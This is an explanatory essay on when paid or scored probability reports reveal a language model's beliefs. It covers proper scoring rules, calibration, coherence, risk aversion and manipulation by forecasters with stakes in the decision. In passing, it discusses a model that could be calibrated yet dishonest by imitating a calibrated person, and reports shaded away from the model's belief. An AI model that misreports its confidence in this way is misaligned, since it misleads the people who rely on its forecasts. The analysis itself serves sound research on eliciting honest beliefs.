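# When Incentivised Reports Reveal an AI System's Beliefs

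## What it would mean for a report to be a belief

An incentivised report is a probability that a forecaster states, or that a trade implies, when a reward depends on the outcome. Psychologists and economists have long paid people in this way to learn what they believe, and researchers now use the same methods with AI systems. Suppose someone asks a language model whether a bill will pass by the end of the year, and the model answers "70%". A reader who cares only about the bill needs to know how often such answers turn out right. Whether the model "thinks" the chance is 70% is a separate question, which depends on whether it would act on the same figure if it had to draft a budget affected by the bill.

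In practice, a probability is a guide to betting. Take a ticket that pays $1 if the bill passes and nothing if it fails. A person who gives the bill a probability q expects the ticket to pay q dollars on average, so buying it at a price p yields an expected gain of q − p, and selling it yields p − q. Someone who gives the bill a 70% chance should buy at 60 cents, sell at 80 cents and be indifferent at 70 cents. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's degree of belief in an event as the price at which that person would either buy or sell such a ticket, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains. The philosopher Frank Ramsey thought of probability more broadly, as a measure of "belief qua basis of action", and observed that in a sense every decision is a bet. Leaving home without an umbrella, for example, is a bet that it won't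 rain.

### Three candidates for a model's belief

Because no part of a language model is labelled as a belief, researchers have looked for beliefs in the probability the model states, the probability it assigns to the tokens of a possible answer, and the probability its choices imply.

The stated figure is the easiest to obtain. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) raises two doubts about it. First, a model draws each fragment of text at random from a probability distribution, so it may answer 70% to one request and 60% to the next, and the request must be repeated many times to see where the answers cluster. Second, models learn to write from human text, so a figure may reproduce the way people talk about bills and parliaments and have no connection to anything else the model does.

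A seemingly more direct approach is to examine the fragments themselves, called tokens. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so a researcher can ask "Will the bill pass?" and read off the probability of "Yes". *Are language models rational?*, a 2024 paper on coherence norms, says a rule is needed to turn these next-token probabilities into a strength of belief in a proposition. Keeling and Street try several such rules. Taking the probability of "Yes" alone leaves out "yes", "sure" and "absolutely". Adding those in still leaves some probability on irrelevant words, so the shares for yes and no do not sum to one. Dividing by the total for all the yes and no words makes the shares sum to one, but it leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the bill. Nobody has a principled way to combine 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably",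 and rewording the question changes the numbers.

Token probabilities also depend on a setting called temperature. The model computes a score for each token, and the program divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. With two possible answers, a probability of 70% at temperature 1 becomes about 84% at temperature 0.5 and about 60% at temperature 2. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice. Even at that temperature, the probabilities can be misleading. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had to divide the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 4.1 before its probabilities matched its success rate on multiple-choice questions. With two possible answers, that division lowers a probability of 97% to 70%.

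For the third candidate, a researcher offers the model bets or decisions and infers the probability that would make sense of its choices. This fits what philosophers call interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. However, the researcher can infer a belief from choices only by also assuming something about what the model wants. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts an event at 60% but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. The bet wins two units or loses one, so anyone who wants as many units as possible on average should accept it at any probability above one third. The model may have refused because the 60% did not affect its choice, but it could also be averse to losses or tend to decline anything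 described as a bet.

The candidates diverge more in some models than in others. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports an audit in which average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the confidence implied by token probabilities on the same questions. One of the models, the small Gemma-3-4B, answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Kumaran and colleagues compared the two measures in four larger models and found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Yet each measure, taken before the model had any option to abstain, helped predict whether it would later answer or abstain, even after accounting for the other, so neither alone fully explains the choice. The gap between stated confidence and choices is narrower in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single underlying probability from many answers and decisions about the same case, and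 for the best models one stated figure achieved over 90% of the inferred probability's predictive success. That result concerns how well the figure ranks cases, and a model can rank cases well even when its figures are on the wrong scale.

Incentives work on choices, so the theory of incentives is most naturally about the third candidate. In this usage, a system's belief is the probability that best accounts for how it acts when its choices depend on the event, and its report is the probability that it states or that its trade implies. Keeling and Street would object that scientists who attribute confidence to models usually mean something stronger, a real internal state that causes behaviour. Belief can be defined by action without settling whether models have such states. Keeling and Street judged the evidence for them inconclusive in 2024, and Kumaran and colleagues have since added some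 evidence. They altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, along a direction associated with confidence, and its rate of abstention fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme to 7.0% at the high-confidence one. They had found that direction by comparing cases where the model leaned strongly towards answering with cases where it leaned weakly, so part of the effect may come from pushing the model towards answering rather than from raising its confidence.

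It does have to specify whose actions count. A model is a fixed set of numerical weights, but each conversation adds its own text, including any reasoning the model writes before it answers. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So the 70% may belong to one conversation, while another with the same model produces 55%.

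### Calibration, coherence and honesty

A report can be calibrated, coherent or honest without being a belief. Reports are calibrated if their probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. They are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, so that, for example, the chances of rain and of no rain sum to one. A report is honest, in the narrow sense used here, if it matches the reporter's belief.

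Consider a weather forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days. Her barometer divides the days into two equally common kinds, one with a 10% chance of rain and one with a 50% chance. She ignores it in public and announces 30% every morning. Over a year it rains on 30% of the days to which she gave 30%, so her calibration is perfect. Her forecasts are also coherent, since she gives dry weather 70%. But on no morning is 30% what she believes. Her bets would give her away: on a day with a low barometer reading she would gladly pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. No comparison of her announcements with the weather record will expose the difference, because calibration does not penalise a forecaster for withholding information. (A proper scoring rule, a formula under which honesty earns the best expected score, does.)

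Language models can be in the same position. Keeling and Street cite a remark by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that calibration "is compatible with a certain kind of dishonesty", since a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. Conversely, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a decision maker can hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith. An investor can be sincere but overconfident, for example.

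Betting provides an exact measure of coherence. De Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities is coherent if and only if no one can make a Dutch book against it, which is a set of bets at those prices that makes a profit whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, and computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. In one case the model gave 0.4000 to a range just below zero, 0.3833 to the adjoining range just above it, and 0.8167 to the two together, although the parts sum to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole collects (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3, or about 0.011, and the payouts cancel in every outcome.

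The average guaranteed profit ranged across the models from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked, though their accuracy differed little. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the profit tenfold. If betting prices define belief, incoherent reports cannot all be the beliefs of a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability. But people also violate those laws, and their incoherent figures may still be sincere. Coherence also guarantees very little, since, as Andrews and Sarkar note, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

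### Training rewards and stated payoffs

An incentive for an AI system can be a training reward or a stated payoff. A training reward is a number that a training procedure uses to change the model's weights. The model's report is scored against the outcome, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring reports more likely. Over many rounds, this selects a model whose reports tend to score well. The model doesn't have to represent the reward or have the goal of getting it. A stated payoff is text in the prompt of a finished model, such as an offer of ten points for a correct forecast, and it doesn't change the weights. The offer can affect the report only if the model's output already varies with the points offered.

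We can't assume that an AI system cares about outcomes in that sense. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries, and found that each model's choices formed a consistent ranking. They then gave the models writing tasks in a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect better work, because work written after a direct plea for effort won 76.8% of its comparisons. The plea made a clear difference in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

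*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) also found no detectable effect from a verbal offer of payment for each correct answer. It tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including sums and Sudoku. This is weaker evidence than the writing experiment, because the models already solved every sum without an offer and may have been unable to do better on the harder tasks. In any case, stating a probability takes less effort than writing a grant proposal, and an offer that doesn't improve a model's writing might still change the probability it states.

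Yamin and colleagues came closer to the case of forecasts by telling models that their medical forecasts would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest probabilities. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers simply repeated the ordinary question, while those from Llama 4 Scout changed considerably more. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 may already have been reporting their beliefs, or the score may have given them no incentive. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

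A stated payoff can also serve as part of the problem a model is solving. Smolin and Wilder offered bets that gained r points if an event occurred and lost one point otherwise, so a bettor maximising average points should accept when the event's probability is above 1/(r + 1). GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models they examined closely, switched from refusing to accepting near that threshold. The model may have followed the decision rule implied by the prompt without any desire for points. That would be enough to infer a belief from its bets, provided that it applied the rule to the same probability that guides its other choices.

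The theory of incentivised reports assumes a person who holds a belief before the experiment and wants more money. Each route satisfies a different one of these two assumptions. When a trained model is offered a stated payoff, its weights are fixed, so whatever it has learned is in place before the offer, although its reasoning may still change the probability. But it is doubtful that the model wants the reward. Yamin and colleagues consider it hard to justify any specific assumption about a language model's preferences, and hard to create credible incentives in a simulated setting.

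When a reward is used in training, the training procedure maximises it, so the model doesn't need to want the reward. But we can no longer assume that the model's belief stays fixed. If 70% of the bills that look alike to the model pass, a suitable reward pushes its reports on them towards 70%, whatever it reported at the start. The same adjustments can change what the model picks up about bills and how it uses that information elsewhere. The reward then either helps create the belief it was supposed to reveal or trains a good forecast that the model doesn't use in its other decisions.

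### What the reading assumes

Even for people, the betting definition has known gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a large bet on sleeping well tonight, which may itself keep the bettor awake, and notes that a dollar means more to a pauper than to a billionaire. To read an incentivised report as the belief of an AI system, one has to assume that:

- the system responds to the reward;
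- it is risk-neutral in the reward, meaning that only the average payoff matters to it and not the spread;
- it has no other stake in the event or in how people use the report;
- it can afford the bet that its belief recommends;
- it cannot affect the outcome;
- the score depends on what actually happened.

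## How proper scoring rules make honesty the best report

If all of these assumptions hold, someone who buys forecasts can choose a payment under which the forecaster does best by stating her belief. The payment follows a scoring rule S(q, y), a function that gives a score for each reported probability q and outcome y. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and higher scores are better. Let p be the forecaster's belief. Since she has to choose q before she knows y, her expected score is

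p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than q = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one.

Some natural rules fail this test. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of paying a forecaster the probability she assigned to the actual outcome. If she reports a probability q that the bill in parliament will pass, she gets q dollars if it passes and 1 − q dollars if it fails. If she believes 70% and says so, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 cents. If she claims to be certain the bill will pass, she expects 70 cents. Under this rule, anyone whose belief is above one half does best to report 100%.

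### The Brier and log scores

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring forecasts by squared distance. For a yes-or-no event the Brier score is

S(q, y) = −(y − q)²,

so a perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecaster who is certain and wrong scores −1. (Brier added up the squared gaps for all the possible outcomes, which doubles these numbers and changes nothing else.) A forecaster who believes p and reports q has an expected score of −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Multiplying this out gives −p + 2pq − q², which is the same as

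−(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only q, which appears only in the first term. That term is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so the honest report is the only one that maximises her expected score. The second term is the loss due to her uncertainty, which she cannot reduce by changing her report.

The derivation holds p fixed while q varies. In his 1956 general account of proper rules, the computer scientist John McCarthy made this assumption explicit by stating that neither the forecaster nor the buyer can influence the event. Most later work makes the same assumption, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

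The log score, which goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It equals ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so the expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). As q increases, this changes at the rate

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

The rate is positive while q is below p and negative once q is above it, so the expected score peaks at q = p. Unlike the Brier score, the log score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

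### What a misreport costs

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance. Her expected Brier score depends on her report as follows.

| Report | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score | Cost of misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.17 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.20 | 0.04 |

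Under the quadratic score, a misreport of size d lowers the expected score by d², whatever the belief. If one unit of score is worth a dollar, a forecaster who believes 0.8 but reports 0.7 loses a cent on average, and one who reports 0.79 loses a hundredth of a cent. The expected log score is also nearly flat around the honest report. With a belief of 0.8, reporting 0.7 lowers it by about 0.026, and reporting 0.79 lowers it by about 0.0003. The same is true of any rule whose expected score varies smoothly with the report, because a smooth curve is level at its peak.

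Because the incentive for honesty is weak near the optimum, a small motive to misreport can overcome it. A forecaster may, for instance, dislike variable payments or benefit if her readers expect a lower figure. If shading a report by d brings a benefit proportional to d and reduces the expected payment by d², the benefit exceeds the loss whenever d is small enough. Larger payments reduce the distortion from a given outside benefit but do not remove it.

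A forecaster also needs many outcomes to learn from the score that honest reports score better on average. Suppose the forecaster correctly believes that an event has a probability of 0.8. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 gains 0.05 when the event happens and loses 0.15 when it doesn't. The average advantage is 0.01, but the standard deviation is 0.08, so the forecaster would need about 250 independent events before the expected advantage was twice its standard error. A report can therefore be ten percentage points away from the belief and still have an expected score within 0.01 of the best possible.

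### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

The Brier and log scores belong to a large family of proper scoring rules. To see what they have in common, let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes p. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.25 at p = 1/2 and rises back to 0 at p = 1. This curve is convex, meaning it never falls below any of its tangent lines.

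Each report q fixes two numbers, the score if the event happens and the score if it doesn't. Plot the first above a belief of 1 and the second above a belief of 0, and join them with a straight line. The height of the line above p is the expected score of someone who believes p and reports q. Choosing a report therefore amounts to choosing a line, and under a proper rule the line for q touches the curve at q:

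S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q)

Here G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. Since all the lines lie on or below the curve, a forecaster who believes p maximises their expected score by picking the line that touches the curve at p. In the Brier example, the line for a report of 0.7 has a height of −0.21 at 0.7 and a slope of 0.4, so it reaches −0.17 at 0.8. The curve is at −0.16 there, so a forecaster who believes 0.8 but reports 0.7 lowers their expected score by 0.01.

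Any convex curve generates a proper rule in this way, and every proper rule has such a curve. For a fixed report, the expected score is a straight-line function of the belief. Under a proper rule, an honest forecaster always gets the highest of these lines, so the honest expected score follows their upper edge, which is convex. If the curve bends everywhere, the rule is strictly proper. If it has a straight stretch, all the reports along that stretch share one line, and a forecaster whose belief lies there has no reason to choose the honest one.

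McCarthy stated the result in 1956 for events with finitely many outcomes, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) also credits Hendrickson and Buehler, who extended it to continuous quantities in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, gave a simpler proof that covers forecasts of any kind of quantity. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that a reader had found an error in the 1956 paper affecting forecasts with just two outcomes. He wrote that he had lost interest by then and never understood the problem.

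### A score as a bundle of small bets

The betting definition of belief gives another way to understand these rules. Imagine a dealer who sells tickets that pay $1 if the event happens, with a few on offer at every price between $0 and $1. A forecaster who thinks the event has probability p wants all the tickets priced below p and none of those above. If the dealer asks her for a probability q and sells her every ticket priced below q, her best answer is p.

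Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) showed that, apart from some irregular cases, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a bundle of bets like this one. Two rules can differ in how many tickets they have at each price, and in a fixed payment that depends on the outcome but not on the report. The number of tickets at a price t, called its weight, corresponds to how sharply the curve G bends there. The Brier score has a weight of 2 at every price. The log score has a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50 cents and about 101 at one cent.

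This explains why the expected loss from a misreport grows with the square of its size. A forecaster who believes 0.8 and reports 0.7 misses the tickets priced between 70 and 80 cents. Under the Brier score, these amount to 2 × 0.1, or a fifth of a ticket. She would have gained an average of 5 cents per ticket, so her expected loss is one cent. If she doubles the misreport by reporting 0.6, she misses twice as many tickets and loses twice as much on each on average, so her expected loss is four cents.

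The weights determine which errors the score penalises most. If a forecaster believes a disaster has a 1% chance but reports 0.1%, the misreport raises their expected penalty by 0.00008 under the Brier score and 0.014 under the log score. A buyer can match the weights to the decisions that depend on the forecast. A firm that can spend t dollars to avoid a loss of one dollar should do so if the probability of the loss is above t, so a buyer who advises firms on cheap protection against rare losses needs most of the weight at low prices. *Trustworthy AI* (Wu, 2025) uses proper scores similarly, to measure how well a rational decision-maker would do with an AI system's predictions.

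A buyer could even put all the weight on a single price. Awarding one point for naming the more likely outcome has the same effect as pricing every ticket at 50 cents. Honesty is still a best response, but reports of 60% and 90% earn the same, so the reporter has no incentive to distinguish between them. A rule is strictly proper only if it puts some weight on every interval of prices, however short.

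### Calibration and discrimination

Proper scores also separate two qualities of a set of forecasts. Group the forecasts by the stated probability q, and let f be the frequency with which the events in a group happen. By the same algebra as before, the average Brier score within the group is −(q − f)² − f(1 − f). If b is the frequency across all the groups, averaging over them gives

average score = −b(1 − b) + average of (f − b)² − average of (q − f)².

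The last term measures miscalibration. The middle term measures discrimination, or how well her forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. The first term depends only on the events. It differs from one set of questions to another, so Brier scores can be compared only when the forecasts are on the same questions.

The weather forecaster's example shows how the terms combine. Her barometer separates days with a 10% chance of rain from days with a 50% chance. A constant forecast of 30% is calibrated but has no discrimination, and its average score is −0.21. If she instead reports 10% and 50% on the respective days, she gains 0.04 in discrimination and scores −0.17. If she exaggerates, reporting 0% on the drier days and 60% on the wetter ones, she keeps the 0.04 but loses 0.01 for miscalibration. Her score is then −0.18, still better than that of the constant forecast. Expected calibration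 error, the average gap between stated probability and frequency, reverses this ranking, because it is 0 for the constant forecast and 0.10 for the exaggerated one.

Meteorologists often adjust for the difficulty of the questions by computing a skill score, which divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. This adjustment can reward dishonest reports. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the original score is proper, although for the Brier score the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

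### Rewarding the search for information

A forecaster can often improve her belief before she reports it. She can read a barometer, and an AI system might search for more documents or reason for longer, though each of these takes time or other resources. All strictly proper scoring rules make it best to report whatever belief results, but they differ in how much a forecaster gains by improving it.

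In the 1950s, McCarthy wanted to pay a weatherman in a way that would lead him to state his actual probabilities and run the experiments the buyer would have chosen. He later described the solution as, in effect, selling the weatherman the buyer's business, along with a fair side bet on the weather. The weatherman then profits from a better forecast just as the business would.

Information is worth the average height of the curve G at the beliefs it leads to, minus the height at the belief the forecaster would hold without it. For the barometer and the Brier score, this is −0.17 − (−0.21), or 0.04. If reading the barometer costs her more than that, she will not read it and will announce 30% every morning. This time 30% is her honest belief, so the rule has elicited it, but the buyer still learns nothing about the day's weather. For a log score multiplied by a constant k, the value is k times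 the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured as entropy. The forum post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* therefore interprets k as the price the buyer pays for a unit of information.

A buyer could increase the incentive by multiplying the payments, so a fair comparison must limit them. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, restricted payments to between 0 and 1 and looked for the proper rule with the largest gain from a fixed piece of work. The best curve is a V with its tip at the belief the forecaster holds before she does the work. In the barometer example, one such rule lets her choose between $1 if it rains and 43 cents if it stays dry. Without the barometer, she expects 30 cents from either choice. With it, she chooses the rain payment on wetter days, expecting 50 cents, and the dry payment on drier days, expecting about 39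 cents. Her average rises by 14 cents, compared with 4 cents under the Brier score.

The V-shaped rule puts all the tickets at the one price where an uninformed forecaster is indifferent, so any news changes her bet. But the buyer learns only whether her belief is above or below 30%. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule restores a unique best report while barely weakening the incentive to gather information. The incentive to report the exact figure is then tiny too, so a rule designed to encourage effort can be a poor way to measure a precise belief.

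To choose the best bounded rule, the buyer also has to know the forecaster's starting belief. Where that rule gives an incentive of c, the Brier score may give as little as c², or 0.01 instead of 0.1. But Li and colleagues proved that if the buyer doesn't know the starting belief, no other rule has a worst case more than 32 times as good as the Brier score's. In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*, Chen and Yu (2021) studied buyers who know only a range of possibilities for what the forecaster might learn. They found conditions under which the Brier score is best and others under which the log score is.

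Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, derived a transformed version of the V shape for a forecaster whose degree of risk aversion is known. But *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) shows that the best rule may have a different shape when the forecaster learns over time and can decide when to stop.

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, examined a forecaster who can keep buying information in small amounts. She has to state the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, and today she can flip it as often as she likes at a cost of c per flip. Each additional flip is worth less than the one before, and she stops when the expected gain falls below c. For small c, a coin with a probability p of heads gets about

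√( p(1 − p)w(p) / (2c) )

flips, where w(p) is the rule's weight on the ticket priced at p. Suppose that a flip costs 0.0001. Under the Brier score she flips a fair coin about 50 times and a coin with a 10% chance of heads about 30 times. Under the log score the p(1 − p) terms cancel, and she flips every coin about 71 times. More precision quickly becomes expensive, because her typical error shrinks only with the fourth root of c. To halve it, the buyer has to make the payments 16 times as large.

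Neyman and colleagues also derived the best rule for each way of penalising errors, holding the average payment fixed. If the buyer cares mainly about avoiding large errors, the weight should be proportional to p(1 − p). This weight is greatest at one half, where the log score's weight is smallest. It peaks there because the flips of a nearly fair coin vary most, so the forecaster needs more of them to reach the same precision.

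## How risk attitudes and outside stakes distort a scored report

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cares only about her expected score does best by reporting what she believes. But many people would rather have $9 for certain than a coin flip for $20, even though the flip is worth $10 on average. Such a person, if paid by score, can misreport to make her payment less variable, in exchange for a slightly lower expected payment.

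### What a risk-averse forecaster reports

Suppose the buyer adds one to the Brier score and pays the result in dollars. A report of q then earns S₁ = 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and S₀ = 1 − q² if it doesn't. Economists describe a person's attitude to risk with a utility function u, which gives the value she places on each amount of money. For a risk-averse person, u rises more and more slowly, so its slope u′, the value of a little extra money, is lower when she has more. With a belief of p, she chooses q to maximise

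p × u(S₁) + (1 − p) × u(S₀).

Raising q slightly increases S₁ at the rate 2(1 − q) and reduces S₀ at the rate 2q. At the best report, the expected gain and loss in utility are equal:

p × u′(S₁) × 2(1 − q) = (1 − p) × u′(S₀) × 2q.

Rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × u′(S₁)/u′(S₀).

Her reported odds therefore equal her believed odds multiplied by the ratio of the value of extra money if the event happens to its value if it doesn't. This formula holds for any smooth, strictly proper rule, because raising a report slightly above q amounts to buying a few more tickets at price q, each of which gains 1 − q dollars if the event happens and loses q dollars if it doesn't. The number of tickets available at that price depends on the rule, but it cancels out of the formula.

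If she is risk-neutral, u′ is constant and she reports her belief. If she is risk-averse and reports more than 0.5, she gets more money when the event happens, so extra money is worth less to her in that case and the formula lowers her odds. At a report of exactly 0.5 she gets 75 cents either way, and the two values are equal. Her best report therefore lies between 0.5 and her belief. These are the reports of a forecaster whose utility is the square root of the payment:

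| Belief | Best report | Expected payment given up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.1 cents |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.4 cents |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.4 cents |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.1 cents |

Someone who enjoys risk errs in the other direction. If utility is the square of the payment, a forecaster who believes 60% reports 80%.

The distortion also depends on what else the forecaster owns. In the table, she has nothing but the payment. If she has another $100, an extra dollar is worth nearly the same to her whatever the payment turns out to be, and she reports 0.7995 when she believes 0.8. Keeping payments small relative to her wealth therefore limits the effect of risk aversion. But small payments also do less to offset any other motive for misreporting, so a buyer can't solve both problems by changing the size of the payment.

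A buyer who knew the forecaster's utility function could undo the distortion, but buyers rarely know it. He could pay the square-root forecaster the square of each original payment, so that her utility would equal the original payment and honest reporting would again be best for her.

### Paying with a chance of a prize

In 2013 the economists Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed a remedy that works without this knowledge. Under their binarized scoring rule, the score sets the forecaster's chance of winning one fixed prize. In the version that Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested on people, the prize is $8. A report of q wins it with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. The overall chance of winning is

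W = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²,

which is highest at q = p. The forecaster's expected utility is

W × u(8) + (1 − W) × u(0) = u(0) + W × (u(8) − u(0)).

The curvature of u depends on how she values amounts between $0 and $8, which she can never receive. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers $8 to nothing therefore does best by making W as large as possible. The organisers can run this without showing her a formula. They can draw two random numbers between 0 and 1 and award the prize if the event happens and her report is above the smaller number, or if it doesn't happen and her report is below the larger one.

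Danz and colleagues tested whether people respond to these incentives as the theory predicts. In their main experiment, they told 60 students the chance that a random draw would pick a red urn over a blue one (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%). The students then had to report that chance, so any other number was a false report. The instructions said that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning, and the screen showed the chance of winning under each outcome for every report the student considered.

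When the true chance was not 50%, 52.8% of reports were false, compared with 24.6% when it was 50%. False reports were off by about 17 percentage points on average. When the true chance was not 50%, more than half of the false reports lay between the true chance and 50%.

Another 60 students also heard that accurate reporting was best but saw no figures for their chances of winning. They reported falsely on uneven chances only 20.3% of the time, with no pull towards the middle. Danz and colleagues gave a different group no figures at the start but told them after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. As this group learned about the incentives, its overall rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

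The figures on the screen help explain why. If the chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins with probability 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. Someone comparing the two pairs of figures sees a gain of 15 points if the urn is blue and a loss of only 5 if it is red, but the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. A calculator that combined the two chances reduced false reports to 39.8% when red and blue were not equally likely, still almost twice the rate among students who saw no figures. Danz and colleagues estimate that trouble combining the chances accounts for about a quarter of the false reports in the main experiment, and other features of the incentives for 37%. They attribute the rest to the task itself, because those also occurred when students saw no figures. The students' measured risk aversion did not predict who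 misreported.

When 162 people chose between pairs of lotteries, with no mention of beliefs, most failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance. Explaining the payment also made reports worse under the ordinary quadratic rule, so the problem isn't unique to the binarized rule. When the chances were uneven, 39.2% of reports were false with the explanation, compared with 25.6% when the researchers withheld the figures. Earlier experiments had found that the binarized rule outperformed the quadratic one.

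Distortions of this size can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which men were more confident than women of winning a tournament. Without the figures, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than equally well-performing women did. With the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest using stronger incentives and asking coarser questions, such as whether a probability is above 30%.

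A language model that can do the arithmetic has less reason to make the students' mistake. But the binarized rule works only if the reporter wants the prize, and a stated prize may give a model no incentive.

### When the report affects a decision

Even a risk-neutral forecaster may misreport if she benefits from what people do with her forecast. Suppose she gains v for each unit by which she raises the reported probability, measured in the same units as the score. Under the Brier score she maximises

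−(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + vq,

and her best report is q = p + v/2, or the nearest possible report if that is below 0 or above 1.

In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes discuss a city that asks climate scientists for the probability of extreme weather before it invests in flood barriers. Suppose the city spends $10 million times the reported probability, and its only adviser has ties to a construction company and receives 0.1% of the spending. Raising her report from 0 to 1 would earn her $10,000. If the city pays her $50,000 per unit of Brier score, v is 0.2 and she reports ten percentage points more than she believes. If she believes the probability is 20%, she reports 30%. This costs her $500 in expected score payments but earns her $1,000 from the flood barrier spending, and the city spends $3 million when it should have spent $2 million.

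The city could subtract the ten points if it knew about her stake. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a report of 30% came from her or from a disinterested scientist who believes 30%.

Wüthrich and colleagues proved that no payment scheme with a finite budget can rule out such manipulation unless the decision ignores the reports. This remains true even if the city also changes how it turns reports into spending. Both results hold because the expected score is flat around the honest report.

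More advisers can reduce the damage. Let the city average n reports, spend L dollars times the average, and divide a payment budget B equally among the advisers. Each report has 1/n of the influence, but it also has 1/n of the budget behind it. An adviser who receives a share c of the spending therefore shifts her report by cL/(2B), however many advisers there are. If C is the sum of all their shares, the city's spending changes by

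C × L² / (2Bn).

Wüthrich and colleagues showed that no mechanism can guarantee less manipulation than this, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Under the formula, a larger panel reduces manipulation only if the new members have no stakes of their own. If every adviser has the same stake, C grows in proportion to n and a larger panel has no advantage.

Decisions with a sharp threshold are harder to protect from manipulation. If the city builds a barrier only when the probability exceeds 30%, an adviser who believes 29.9% can trigger construction by moving her report a fraction of a percentage point. For a decision that jumps by d, Wüthrich and colleagues showed that some combination of beliefs and stakes produces an error of at least d/16, however large the budget. For decisions that respond more gradually, they designed a payment rule that puts more weight on the probabilities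 where a small change in the report matters most. If the stake is a bribe from a third party, a large enough budget can prevent manipulation, because bribery then costs the third party more than it gains.

For a language model, v could come from a preference about what its readers do. But Zhou and Ackerman found no sign in their writing experiment that such preferences work as incentives.

### A stake in the event itself

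A forecaster may also care whether the event happens, whatever anyone does with her report, as a homeowner who forecasts floods would. If she is risk-neutral, her stake does not affect which report is best for her, because her expected loss from a flood is the same whatever she reports.

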